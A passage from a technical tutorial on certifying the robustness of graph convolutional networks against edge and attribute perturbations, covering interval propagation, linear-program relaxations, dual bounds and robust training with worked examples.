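A verifier can ignore edge additions when the attack has already happened. *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) assumes that the observed graph may already contain edges that an attacker inserted, so the unknown clean graph is one of those that the verifier can reach by deleting edges. If no permitted deletion changes the prediction, the inserted edges cannot have changed it either, provided that there are no more of them than the budget allows. For a fraud detector, such a certificate would show that recent payments did not cause the current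 prediction, but it would not cover payments that the fraudster has yet to make.

### Edges just outside the neighbourhood of a GCN

In the induction, the value a node sends along an edge depends only on the node's own previous value. In a GCN, the coefficient $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ also depends on how many edges the sender has, and some of those edges may lead out of the slice.

Take a GCN with one message-passing step. The target $t$ has a single neighbour $u$, and $u$ has one other neighbour, $w$. Counting self-edges, $d_t = 2$ and $d_u = 3$. Let $t$ have the value 9 and $u$ the value −10, and let the margin be their weighted sum:

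$$\frac{9}{2} - \frac{10}{\sqrt{3 \cdot 2}} \approx 4.5 - 4.08 = 0.42.$$

If the attacker deletes the edge between $u$ and $w$, $d_u$ falls to 2 and the margin becomes $4.5 - 10/\sqrt{4} = -0.5$, so the prediction changes. This happens even though $w$ is two hops from the target $t$ and the network takes only one step. The attributes of $w$ never reach $t$, but the edge between $u$ and $w$ affects the weight given to $u$.

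The order of operations matters even without an attack. In the same example, if a program cuts out the one-hop neighbourhood before computing the coefficients, $u$ appears to have only two edges, and the program gets a margin of −0.5 for the unchanged graph. Zügner and Günnemann avoid this in their attribute certificates by computing the coefficients from the whole graph and then slicing the matrix. Because the edges are fixed, those coefficients stay correct whichever attributes change.

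When edges can change, the verifier also has to keep every fragile edge that touches a node within $K$ hops of the target, including edges between two boundary nodes and edges that lead out of the slice. It doesn't need the attributes of nodes outside the slice. For each boundary node, it only has to track how many of the edges leading outside the attacker has changed and count those changes against the budgets.

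Mean aggregation doesn't have this problem, because it divides by the number of edges into the receiving node, and the senders of all those edges are already in the slice.

### Why sampling neighbours proves nothing about the full network

If a slice is still too large, keeping only a random sample of each node's neighbours, or only those that seem most influential, changes the network that the verifier analyses. The verifier may then certify a prediction that is not robust, or report a robust one as not robust.

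In the original five-node example, $t$ is robust if the attacker may delete only one of the edges $r \to a$ and $s \to b$. If the analyst drops $b$ and $s$ to save work, the margin at $t$ becomes $h_a - 1$, which falls to −1 when the attacker deletes $r \to a$. The verifier then reports a counterexample that does not exist in the full network. Running the full network on the changed graph would reveal the error.

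The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the attacker may delete both edges, and the analyst keeps $b$ but treats its value as a constant 2. The verifier checks only the deletion of $r \to a$, finds a margin of 1 and returns "robust", although deleting both edges changes the prediction. The output contains no counterexample that the analyst could check to find the mistake.

Some networks sample neighbours when they make predictions, so the prediction for the same graph can vary between runs. A certificate for such a network must either cover every sample the network could draw or hold with a stated probability.

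If analysing a neighbour in full would take too much computation, a verifier can safely replace the neighbour's value with an interval containing every value it could take on any graph in the perturbation set. In the last example, the interval for $h_b$ would be from 0 to 2. Combining $h_b = 0$ with the deletion of $r \to a$ gives a margin of −1, so the verifier would no longer certify $t$.

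## Bounding a node's values when its neighbours can change

The ends of an interval like the one for $h_b$ (0 and 2) are called the value's activation bounds. A verifier can compute such bounds for every value that the target depends on, one message-passing step at a time, without listing any graphs. This procedure is called interval propagation. It takes little computation, and the verifiers of Zügner and Günnemann, Hojny and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all use some form of it.

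### Weights and ReLUs

$\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ denote the lower and upper bounds on a value $x$. If the attacker cannot change an attribute, both bounds equal its actual value. If a real-valued attribute may vary, its initial bounds are the endpoints of its permitted interval.

Now take a weighted sum $y = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. It is smallest when every $x_i$ with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every $x_i$ with a negative weight is at its upper bound. With $w_i^+ = \max(w_i, 0)$ and $w_i^- = \min(w_i, 0)$, the bounds are

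$$\underline{y} = \sum_i \big(w_i^+ \underline{x}_i + w_i^- \overline{x}_i\big) + b, \qquad \overline{y} = \sum_i \big(w_i^+ \overline{x}_i + w_i^- \underline{x}_i\big) + b.$$

The output of a ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the verifier can apply the ReLU to each bound separately. For instance, if $y = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, with $x_1$ in $[0,1]$ and $x_2$ in $[1,2]$, then $y$ lies in $[-5, 0]$. After the ReLU the interval is $[0,0]$, so the verifier can treat this value as the constant zero on every permitted graph. If both bounds on $y$ were positive, the ReLU would change nothing. ReLUs are difficult when their input may be either positive or negative, and narrower intervals leave fewer of these.

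Zügner and Günnemann's published formulas for the later steps of a GCN leave out the bias and the ReLU, but a program needs both. If it omits a bias of 1, for example, both ends of the interval are off by 1, and the interval may no longer contain the true value.

### Flipping binary attributes

Intervals work badly for binary attributes. Any attribute the attacker may flip has the interval $[0,1]$, however few flips the budget allows, so on Cora-ML the verifier would in effect let the attacker rewrite all 2,879 attributes of every node in the neighbourhood. Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, name discrete inputs and repeated aggregation over neighbours as the two obstacles to reusing existing verification techniques on GCNs.

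Zügner and Günnemann get around the first obstacle by counting flips during the first message-passing step and using intervals only afterwards. Before the first ReLU, the $j$-th value of node $v$ in a GCN is

$$y_{vj} = \sum_{u} \sum_{d} \hat{A}_{vu} X_{ud} W_{dj} + b_j,$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ and its neighbours, $d$ runs over the attributes, and $\hat{A}_{vu}$ is the coefficient on the message from $u$ to $v$. Flipping attribute $d$ of node $u$ changes $y_{vj}$ by

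$$e_{ud} = \hat{A}_{vu}\,(1 - 2X_{ud})\,W_{dj}.$$

For the upper bound, the verifier takes the $q$ largest positive effects at each node $u$, pools them, and adds the $Q$ largest in the pool to the value on the original graph. For the lower bound, it does the same with the most negative effects.

Suppose $v$ has a single neighbour $u$, with degrees $d_v = 2$ and $d_u = 8$, counting self-edges. The coefficient is $1/2$ for $v$'s own attributes and $1/\sqrt{16} = 1/4$ for those of $u$. There are four words, and the bias is 0.25.

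| Word | Weight | In $v$? | Effect of flipping it at $v$ | In $u$? | Effect of flipping it at $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | no | +2.5 | yes | −1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | no | +2 | no | +1 |
| 3 | −3 | yes | +1.5 | no | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | no | +0.5 | no | +0.25 |

On the original graph the value is $-1.5 + 1.25 + 0.25 = 0$. The attacker can flip at most one attribute per node and two in total. The largest increase from a single flip is 2.5 at $v$ and 1 at $u$, so the upper bound is 3.5. No flip at $v$ lowers the value, and the largest decrease from a flip at $u$ is 1.25, so the lower bound is −1.25. If the verifier instead gave every attribute the interval $[0,1]$, the bounds would be −2 and 7.75.

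Zügner and Günnemann prove that these are the tightest possible bounds on the value. The effects of the flips add up, so the flips that the verifier selects reach the bound exactly, and no other permitted selection has a larger total.

The computation is also fast. Computing one value at every node of a graph with $N$ nodes, $E$ edges and $D$ attributes takes time proportional to $ND + Eq$. On Cora-ML, with $q = 29$, this sum is about 8.9 million, nearly all of it from reading the attribute table once. After the first step the values are no longer binary, so the verifier continues with ordinary intervals.

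### Adding and deleting edges

When edges can change, the verifier also has to bound the aggregated message. Liu and colleagues divide the nodes that could send a message to $v$ into fixed neighbours, deletable neighbours and addable nodes, which have no edge into $v$ yet. The attacker can make at most $s = \min(q_v, Q)$ edits to the edges into $v$. The task is to bound one entry of the message, given an interval for each sender.

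In the paper's example, a node has one fixed neighbour with a value in $[0,1]$ and two neighbours that an attacker can delete, with values in $[2,3]$ and $[3,5]$. The attacker can also add either of two other nodes as neighbours, with values in $[-3,4]$ and $[-2,2]$, but can make only one edit in total.

For sum aggregation, Hojny and colleagues start with the original neighbours and then apply the most damaging edits. Deleting $u$ removes its lower bound from the total, and adding $u$ puts its lower bound in, so the lower bound on the sum is

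$$\underline{z} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \underline{h}_u + \min_{|S| \le s} \sum_{u \in S} \delta_u, \qquad \delta_u = \begin{cases} -\underline{h}_u & \text{if } u \text{ is deletable,} \\ \phantom{-}\underline{h}_u & \text{if } u \text{ is addable.} \end{cases}$$

The minimum is the sum of the $s$ most negative $\delta_u$, or of all the negative ones if there are fewer than $s$. To find the upper bound, the verifier uses upper bounds throughout and takes the maximum. In the example, the lower bounds of the original neighbours add up to 5. The worst edit, either deleting the neighbour with bounds $[3,5]$ or adding the node with bounds $[-3,4]$, subtracts 3 and gives a lower bound of 2.

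Liu and colleagues restate this rule in a compact form that is easy to misread. Taken literally, this form subtracts the deleted neighbour's upper bound, 5, from a total that included only its lower bound, 3. The resulting bound, 0, is sound but looser than necessary.

Max aggregation needs a different rule because an attacker lowers a maximum by deleting the neighbours with the highest values, and adding a node never lowers it as long as some neighbour remains. If $v$ has a fixed neighbour, the lower bound is the larger of the highest lower bound among the fixed neighbours and the $(s+1)$-th highest lower bound among the deletable ones. If the attacker can delete all the deletable neighbours, only the fixed neighbours count. If $s$ is at least 1, the upper bound is the highest upper bound among all the original and addable nodes.

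If a node has no fixed neighbours, an attacker with enough edits can delete every incoming edge, and the network then sets the message to 0. With one more edit, the attacker can add a neighbour with a negative value, which becomes the maximum. The verifier's bounds have to include both cases.

With mean aggregation, each edit also changes the number that the sum is divided by. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the number of deletions $i$ and additions $j$ first. Once these are fixed, so is the divisor, and the attacker's best choice is to delete the highest lower bounds and add the lowest. With $n$ original neighbours,

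$$\underline{z} = \min_{i + j \le s} \frac{L_{\text{fixed}} + L_{\text{del}}(i) + L_{\text{add}}(j)}{n - i + j},$$

where $L_{\text{fixed}}$ is the sum of the fixed neighbours' lower bounds, $L_{\text{del}}(i)$ is the sum over the deletable neighbours after removing the $i$ highest, and $L_{\text{add}}(j)$ is the sum of the $j$ lowest among the addable nodes. The numbers $i$ and $j$ cannot exceed the sizes of their groups, and the mean of an empty neighbourhood is again 0. For the upper bound, the attacker deletes the lowest upper bounds and adds the highest, and the verifier takes the maximum.

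For each $i$, a short search finds the best $j$, so the verifier does not have to try every pair $(i,j)$. Each addition replaces the mean with a weighted average of the old mean and the new value. Because the attacker adds the most useful nodes first, once an addition fails to help, no later one will.

With only one edit, the example is small enough to check by hand.

| Edit | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
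| None | [5, 9] | [3, 5] | [1.67, 3] |
| Delete the neighbour in [2, 3] | [3, 6] | [3, 5] | [1.5, 3] |
| Delete the neighbour in [3, 5] | [2, 4] | [2, 3] | [1, 2] |
| Add the node in [−3, 4] | [2, 13] | [3, 5] | [0.5, 3.25] |
| Add the node in [−2, 2] | [3, 11] | [3, 5] | [0.75, 2.75] |
| **Bounds with one edit** | **[2, 13]** | **[2, 5]** | **[0.5, 3.25]** |
| Bounds without a budget | [−5, 15] | [−3, 5] | [−1.67, 3.33] |

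The budget improves the lower bounds most, turning a negative bound into a positive one for all three functions. The upper bound for the mean improves by less than 0.1. For max, part of the lower bound's improvement comes from a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues' budget-free method takes the lowest of all five lower bounds, −3, even though the fixed neighbour is always present and so keeps the maximum at 0 or above. Lu and colleagues' budget-free rule accounts for this and gives 0, so the budget itself only raises the bound from 0 to 2.

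The lower bound in Lu and colleagues' rule for the mean has a more serious misprint, a maximum in place of a minimum. In the example without a budget, this would give a lower bound of 0 for a mean that can fall to −1.67. A verifier using such a bound could issue false certificates.

A larger edit budget tightens the bounds less. In the slides for their paper, Hojny and colleagues give an example with sum aggregation, where three original neighbours have values in $[1,2]$, $[2,3]$ and $[3,4]$ and three addable nodes have values in $[-4,-3]$, $[-3,-2]$ and $[-2,-1]$. With no limit on edits, the bounds are −9 and 9. A budget of three edits raises the lower bound to −4, but the upper bound stays at 9 because the original neighbours' values can already sum to 9. With six edits the attacker can change every edge, so the lower bound is −9 again.

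### Spending the same budget at every node

Liu and colleagues prove that their bounds for max and mean are tight, meaning that some permitted choice of edits and sender values reaches them. The proof applies to one entry at one node and takes the senders' intervals as given. The bounds can still be very loose for the network as a whole, because the verifier lets the attacker use the full budget separately at each node.

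In the five-node example, the attacker may delete either $r \to a$ or $s \to b$ but not both. The verifier bounds $h_a$ allowing for the deletion of $r \to a$, and bounds $h_b$ allowing for the deletion of $s \to b$. Both intervals are $[0,2]$. At $t$ it adds the two lower bounds and subtracts 1, which gives a margin of −1. Because the attacker cannot delete both edges, the true worst-case margin is 1, so $t$ is robust but the verifier leaves it undecided.

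The gap widens as the neighbourhood grows. If $t$ had $d$ neighbours like $a$ and $b$, each with its own leaf, one deletion would leave a margin of $2d - 3$, which is 17 for ten neighbours. The computed bound would still be −1 for any $d$.

With more steps, the verifier applies the budget more times. With three steps and two incoming edges per node, it bounds the values of seven nodes after the first step, three after the second and one after the third, so it applies the budget eleven separate times. The edits can also be inconsistent, since an edge can be missing in the bounds for one step and present in the bounds for the next. Attribute edits can be inconsistent too, because Zügner and Günnemann's first-step bound uses a new set of $Q$ flips for every value at every node.

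In their three-step Cora network with sum aggregation, Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the upper and lower bounds before each ReLU and at the output. With one deletion allowed and this budget taken into account at each node, the average distance was 0.58 in the first step, 7.46 in the second and 91.94 in the third. Some of this growth may be real, because a change to one node can have larger effects in later steps, so the figures don't show how much comes from using the budget repeatedly.

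The underlying difficulty, known as the dependency problem, is that intervals do not record when two values depend on the same thing. If $x$ lies in $[0,2]$, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in $[-2,2]$, although the answer is always 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* notes that symbolic methods reduce such overestimates by propagating expressions instead of numbers. In the five-node example, let $x$ be 1 if the attacker deletes $r \to a$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ do the same for $s \to b$. Then $h_a = 2 - 2x$ and $h_b = 2 - 2y$, so the margin is $3 - 2x - 2y$. The attacker can delete at most one of these edges, so $x + y \le 1$ and the margin is at least 1, which certifies $t$.

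This argument uses the expressions for $h_a$ and $h_b$ and the single limit on $x + y$. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) provides the first part. It represents the possible values as polynomials in shared variables, so that an uncertain edge has the same status everywhere it affects the result. But each variable ranges over its own interval independently of the others, so the representation does not by itself limit how many edges change, and it therefore lacks the limit on $x + y$ needed in the five-node example.

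Other methods keep the intervals and add a budget constraint for the whole graph. The intervals are then a starting point for a linear or mixed-integer program, and an exact search can recompute them whenever it fixes an edge as present or absent.

### Multiplying by the weights before aggregating

The verifier can also count the budget more than once within a single node, because a message has several entries. Suppose $v$ has two deletable neighbours with known values $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and the attacker can delete one of them. The next value is the sum of the message's two entries, so both weights are 1. If the verifier aggregates first, it bounds each entry separately. The first entry falls to 0 if the attacker deletes the first neighbour, and the second falls to 0 if it deletes the other. Adding the two bounds gives a lower bound of 0, although no single deletion brings both entries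 to 0.

For sum and mean, the verifier can avoid this by multiplying each neighbour's values by the weights before aggregating. Each neighbour then contributes the single number 4, so deleting one neighbour reduces a sum of 8 to 4.

| Aggregation | Actual values | Aggregate first | Multiply first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 or 8 | [0, 8] | [4, 8] |
| Mean | 4 | [0, 8] | [4, 4] |
| Max | 4 or 8 | [0, 8] | [4, 4], which is wrong |

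Lu and colleagues prove that multiplying first never gives looser bounds for sum and mean. A short argument covers the case with a budget too. Let $S$ be a permitted set of edits, and let $c_i(S)$ be the largest contribution that entry $i$ of the message can make to the next value under those edits. Then

$$\max_S \sum_i c_i(S) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_S c_i(S).$$

The left side is the upper bound from multiplying first, where the same set of edits must be used for all entries, and the right side is the upper bound from aggregating first, where each entry can have its own set. For the lower bounds, the inequality is reversed. The order does not affect the network's actual output, because weighting a sum or a mean gives the same result as summing or averaging the weighted values.

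With max aggregation, applying the weights before aggregating can change the result. The entry-by-entry maximum of $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ is $(4,4)$, which gives 8 when both weights are 1, while the maximum of the two weighted values is 4. A verifier that multiplied first would therefore analyse a different network and miss the true value of 8. A single negative weight can also change the result, since $-\max(1,3)$ is −3 but $\max(-1,-3)$ is −1. The verifier therefore has to aggregate first, even though this gives a wider interval.

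For sum aggregation, Hojny and colleagues already multiply each neighbour's values by the weights before choosing the edits, while Liu and colleagues bound the message first. Multiplying first can also save work, because when one node's bounds change and it sends messages to $k$ others, the verifier multiplies by the weights once instead of $k$ times.

At the output, a verifier can certify more nodes by bounding the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus a rival's, than by bounding each score separately. Because the last step has no ReLU, the verifier can subtract the rival's weights and bias from those of the predicted class and bound the result directly. With separate bounds, it can certify the node only if the lower bound of the predicted class exceeds the upper bound of every rival. Suppose the predicted class scores $h + 1$ and a rival scores $h$, with $h$ in $[0,2]$. The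 separate bounds are $[1,3]$ and $[0,2]$, which overlap, so this test fails even though the margin is always 1. Subtracting the weights first cancels $h$ and gives a bound of exactly 1.

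## Certifying attribute changes with a linear program

Interval propagation lets the attacker use the full budget again at every node. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann avoided much of this overcounting by searching for the worst-case margin with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The program applies one budget to the whole neighbourhood. It covers flips of binary attributes in a GCN whose edges stay fixed.

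### Relaxing the ReLUs and the attributes

The exact worst-case margin is hard to find for two reasons. The attributes can only be 0 or 1, so there are too many combinations to try. The ReLUs also make the margin a nonconvex function of the attributes, so a search that improves its answer step by step can get stuck before it reaches the worst case. Zügner and Günnemann relax both the 0/1 constraint and the ReLUs.

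For the ReLUs, they use a technique that Wong and Kolter had developed for ordinary neural networks in 2018. Let $y$ be the input to a ReLU and $h$ its output, and suppose the activation bounds on $y$ are $\underline{y}$ and $\overline{y}$. The ReLU is uncertain only when these bounds have different signs. The program then treats $h$ as a separate variable and requires only that

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge y, \qquad h \le \frac{\overline{y}\,(y - \underline{y})}{\overline{y} - \underline{y}}.$$

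On a plot of $h$ against $y$, these constraints enclose a triangle. The ReLU curve forms the two lower edges, and the straight line between the curve's endpoints forms the upper edge. The program allows any point in the triangle, including points that the real network can never produce.

Tighter activation bounds make the triangle smaller. In the four-word example of the previous section, the value before the ReLU was 0 on the original graph, and its bounds were −1.25 and 3.5. The real output is 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.92. With the looser bounds of −2 and 7.75, it would allow any output up to 1.59.

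The second relaxation lets each attribute take any value between 0 and 1 and measures the budgets by total change instead of the number of flips:

$$0 \le \tilde X_{ud} \le 1, \qquad \sum_d |\tilde X_{ud} - X_{ud}| \le q \;\text{ for every node } u, \qquad \sum_{u,d} |\tilde X_{ud} - X_{ud}| \le Q.$$

Half a flip uses half a unit of budget. The absolute values are linear, because $|\tilde X_{ud} - X_{ud}|$ is $\tilde X_{ud}$ when the original attribute is 0 and $1 - \tilde X_{ud}$ when it is 1. The message-passing steps are also linear once the edges are fixed, so the problem is a linear program. Every allowed set of whole flips is still feasible, so the program's minimum is never higher than the true worst-case margin.

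A small network illustrates the linear program's advantage over interval bounds. The target $t$ has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, each with two attributes that are 0 in the original graph. The first step computes $y_a = 2x_{a1} - 2x_{a2}$ from only $a$'s own attributes, and does the same for $b$. The second step gives $t$ a margin of $\beta - h_a - h_b$, where $\beta$ is a bias. The attacker can flip one attribute in total.

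The worst flip sets $x_{a1}$ or $x_{b1}$ to 1. One of the two hidden values rises to 2, the other stays at 0, and the margin is $\beta - 2$. Interval propagation bounds $h_a$ and $h_b$ by 2 each, which gives $\beta - 4$. In the linear program, $y_a$ and $y_b$ have bounds of −2 and 2, so the upper edges of the triangles are $h_a \le 1 + y_a/2$ and $h_b \le 1 + y_b/2$. One flip can raise $y_a + y_b$ by at most 2, which limits $h_a + h_b$ to 3 and gives a bound of $\beta - 3$. The remaining error comes from the ReLU relaxation, because after a flip at $a$, $y_b$ is still 0 but its triangle allows $h_b = 1$.

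### Does relaxing the attributes cost anything?

Zügner and Günnemann state a theorem that the relaxed program always has an optimal solution in which every attribute is 0 or 1. By this theorem, allowing fractions leaves the minimum unchanged, and only the ReLU relaxation loses precision. They summarise this on a conference poster as "no (additional) relaxation error". The example above is consistent with the theorem. Half a flip of $x_{a1}$ and half a flip of $x_{b1}$ make $y_a = y_b = 1$, and each hidden value can then be 1.5. The total is 3, the same as for one whole flip.

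The theorem fails for some other networks. In one counterexample, the target node has no neighbours and a single attribute $x$, originally 0, which the attacker may flip. The network has two hidden values, with inputs $y_1 = 1 - 2x$ and $y_2 = 2x - 1$, and the margin is $h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$.

| $x$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Smallest $h_1 + h_2$ in the triangles | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
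| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The minimum is 0.5 when the attributes are binary, even with the ReLUs relaxed. Allowing fractional attributes lowers it to −0.5, so the attribute relaxation alone prevents this robust node from being certified.

The published proof starts from the best solution of the dual program, described below, and selects the flips that do the most damage under it. It then assumes that these flips are also optimal in the original linear program, which isn't true here. The error does not invalidate any certificate, because allowing fractional flips can only lower the minimum. But when the program leaves a node undecided, the fractional flips may be part of the reason, along with the ReLUs.

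If the verifier replaces every ReLU with a fixed straight line, as the fast version of the method does, the resulting bound is linear in the attributes, so fractional flips can't worsen it more than whole flips can.

### The dual as a backward pass

A target on Cora-ML with ten nodes in its neighbourhood has 28,790 attribute variables, and the verifier must solve a separate program for each rival class. Zügner and Günnemann considered general-purpose solvers too slow for this, so they used the dual program. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem over different variables. Any feasible solution of the dual has a value no higher than the original minimum, so the verifier can stop at the first feasible solution with a positive value.

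For this network, the verifier can compute a dual value by working backwards from the margin to the attributes. It first writes the margin as a weighted sum of hidden values. Where a hidden value $h$ has a negative weight, the attacker gains by raising it, so the verifier replaces $h$ with the upper edge of its triangle. Where the weight is positive, the attacker gains by lowering $h$, so the verifier replaces it with $\omega y$ for some $\omega$ between 0 and 1. $\omega y$ is a valid lower bound because $h$ is at least 0 and at least $y$. If the ReLU is not uncertain, the verifier uses $y$ or 0.

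Each replacement can only lower the expression. The verifier then writes every $y$ in terms of the previous step's values at the node and its neighbours, and repeats the procedure until only attributes remain:

$$z_{c^*}(\tilde X) - z_c(\tilde X) \;\ge\; g_0 + \sum_{u,d} a_{ud}\,\tilde X_{ud}.$$

This computation uses the network's weights and neighbour coefficients in reverse order, so Zügner and Günnemann describe it as a backward pass on a graph network. In the example with $a$ and $b$, it gives $\beta - 2 - x_{a1} + x_{a2} - x_{b1} + x_{b2}$.

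What remains is to find the worst permitted flips in a linear expression. Flipping attribute $d$ of node $u$ lowers the bound by

$$\Delta_{ud} = \max\{0,\; -a_{ud}(1 - 2X_{ud})\}.$$

The verifier selects the worst flips by pooling the $q$ largest damages at each node and taking the $Q$ largest from the pool, as it does for the first-step activation bounds. Here it does this only once, for the whole margin, and subtracts the sum of these $Q$ damages from the bound's value at the original attributes.

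In the dual program, this selection appears as a set of prices. The variable $\rho$ is a price per flip for using the global budget, and $\eta_u$ is a price per flip for using the local budget at $u$. For any prices that are not negative, the total damage is at most

$$Q\rho + q\sum_u \eta_u + \sum_{u,d} \max\{\Delta_{ud} - \eta_u - \rho,\; 0\}.$$

This holds because the damage of each flip is at most $\rho + \eta_u$ plus any excess over that amount. The attacker's flips add $\rho$ at most $Q$ times and each $\eta_u$ at most $q$ times, and the last sum includes every possible excess.

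The optimal dual variables have a closed form, so the verifier does not have to search for them. Let $o_u$ be the $q$-th largest damage at node $u$, and pool the $q$ largest damages from every node. Then $\rho$ is the $Q$-th largest damage in the pool, and $\eta_u = \max\{0, o_u - \rho\}$. Suppose one node has damages of 5, 4 and 3, another has 2 and 1, and the budgets are $q = 2$ and $Q = 3$. The worst permitted flips have damages of 5, 4 and 2, which total 11. The formula sets $\rho$ to 2 and $\eta_u$ to 2 and 0 for the two nodes, and the bound is $6 + 4 + 1 = 11$. Setting all the dual variables to zero would give 15, which is also a valid bound but ignores both budgets.

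Only the slopes $\omega$ are left to choose. The verifier can improve them by gradient ascent, or use the default of setting each one to $\overline{y}/(\overline{y} - \underline{y})$, the slope of the triangle's upper edge. With the default slopes, checking a node takes about as much computation as running the sliced network once per class.

Zügner and Günnemann found that using the default instead of optimised slopes lowered the largest budget $Q$ at which they could certify a node by an average of 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed, a third citation graph. They call the difference negligible and use the default in the rest of their experiments. That seems fair for the first two graphs, but less so for PubMed, where the largest budget for an ordinarily trained network averaged only 5.8 flips with the default.

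### Testing the worst flips on the real network

The flips that lower the linear bound most are also a natural candidate for an attack, because they respect both budgets and the verifier has already found them. The verifier applies them to the original attributes and runs the network with its real ReLUs. If the predicted class changes, the flips are a counterexample to robustness.

In the example with $a$ and $b$, the candidate attack sets $x_{a1}$ to 1. The outcome depends on the bias $\beta$, which is also the margin on the original graph.

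| $\beta$ | Interval bound | Linear program bound | Real margin after the candidate attack | Result from the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Robust |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Not robust |

The node in the second row is robust, since the candidate attack happens to be the worst one. The verifier can't prove this, because its bound is below zero and it has tested only one attack.

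The relaxations loosen the lower bound by at most the gap between that bound and the actual margin after the attack. When Zügner and Günnemann optimised the slopes, this gap was zero for most nodes, so the bound was the exact worst-case margin for those nodes. With the default slopes, the gaps were larger but still small for most nodes.

### How robust ordinary networks were

Zügner and Günnemann tested GCNs with one hidden layer of width 32 on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. They trained the networks with 10% of the nodes labeled and averaged their training results over five random choices of labeled nodes. The local budget of 1% of the attributes is about 37 flips per node on Citeseer, but only 5 on PubMed, which has 500 attributes. At a global budget of 12, the local limit therefore matters only on PubMed, where an attacker who uses all 12 flips must spread them over at least three nodes.

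With ordinary training and $Q = 12$, the method certified 54% of nodes on Cora-ML, 17% on Citeseer and 15% on PubMed. On Cora-ML it also found counterexamples for about a quarter of the nodes, leaving roughly one in five undecided. At most 30% of nodes were undecided on any of the graphs, so the low figures for Citeseer and PubMed mostly reflect fragile networks.

### Training for larger certified margins

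The dual bound is differentiable, so a training algorithm can adjust the weights to raise it. Let $g_c$ be the lower bound on a node's margin against rival class $c$. Robust cross-entropy, Wong and Kolter's approach for ordinary networks, puts these worst-case bounds into the usual training loss in place of the real scores. That loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so training pushes the network towards extreme confidence even on the worst permitted input.

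Zügner and Günnemann proposed a robust hinge loss that stops at a chosen margin $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}_M = \sum_{c \ne c^*} \max\{0,\; M - g_c\}.$$

The robustness loss is zero when every $g_c$ is at least $M$, so larger margins do not reduce it further. If $M = 2$ and the bound against one rival class is 0.5, that class adds 1.5 to the loss. Zügner and Günnemann add the robustness loss to the ordinary cross-entropy, which they compute from the exact network. The relaxed network affects only the robustness loss, and once all nodes have the required margin, training minimizes only the cross-entropy.

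The hinge loss also works for nodes whose true class is unknown, with $c^*$ set to the class the network currently predicts. Because that prediction may be wrong, Zügner and Günnemann require a smaller margin for these nodes, $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, than for labelled nodes, $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. They describe these margins as worst-case probabilities of 60% and 90%, which is accurate only with two classes. With seven classes, as in Cora-ML, the same margins guarantee only 20% and 60%.

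They trained first on the labelled nodes until the loss settled, then on all nodes. The activation bounds depend on the weights, so the program had to recompute them throughout training, which was the least efficient part. The next table gives the results for networks trained to withstand 12 flips.

| Graph | Training | Certified at $Q = 12$ | Average largest certified $Q$ | Accuracy, labelled nodes | Accuracy, unlabelled nodes |
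|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 54% | 16.4 | 100% | 83% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 77% | 38.6 | 100% | 83% |
| | Hinge, labelled nodes | 74% | 32.5 | 100% | 83% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 91% | 35.6 | 100% | 83% |
| Citeseer | Ordinary | 17% | 6.8 | 100% | 67% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 58% | 18.6 | 99% | 69% |
| | Hinge, labelled nodes | 54% | 15.5 | 99% | 68% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 76% | 18.5 | 99% | 68% |
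| PubMed | Ordinary | 15% | 5.8 | 99% | 86% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 62% | 50.7 | 88% | 84% |
| | Hinge, labelled nodes | 62% | 48.6 | 90% | 85% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 63% | 47.6 | 90% | 86% |

Accuracy on unlabelled nodes barely changed. Including those nodes in the hinge loss raised the certified share by 17 percentage points on Cora-ML and 22 on Citeseer, but by only one on PubMed. Robust cross-entropy had the highest average certified budget on all three graphs. This is consistent with the hinge loss, which stops decreasing once a margin reaches its target.

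The PubMed averages are close to 50 even though more than a third of the nodes have no certificate at a global budget of 12. The local budget may explain part of this. A neighbourhood of ten nodes allows at most 50 flips on PubMed, so a node that withstands 50 flips also withstands any larger global budget.

A higher certified share does not prove that a network is more robust, since training could just make the bounds tighter. On Citeseer, though, about two thirds of the nodes had counterexamples after ordinary training. After robust training, 76% were certified, so at most 24% could have counterexamples, and most of the improvement must be real. Nearly a quarter of the nodes still have no certificate, so the result does not fully support Zügner and Günnemann's remark that an attack with at most 12 flips "cannot do any harm" to this network.

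Some certified predictions are also wrong. On Cora-ML, the accuracies in the table imply that about 85% of all predictions were correct, while 91% were certified. At least 6% of nodes therefore had a wrong prediction that no permitted change could correct.

Training for a larger budget lowered accuracy modestly. When Zügner and Günnemann raised the budget from 12 to 48 flips on Citeseer, accuracy fell from 99% to 87% on labelled nodes and from 68% to 66% on unlabelled ones. Among the networks they trained for different budgets on Cora-ML, each had the highest certified share at its own training budget. Someone who wants certificates at a particular $Q$ should therefore train for that $Q$.

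### What followed

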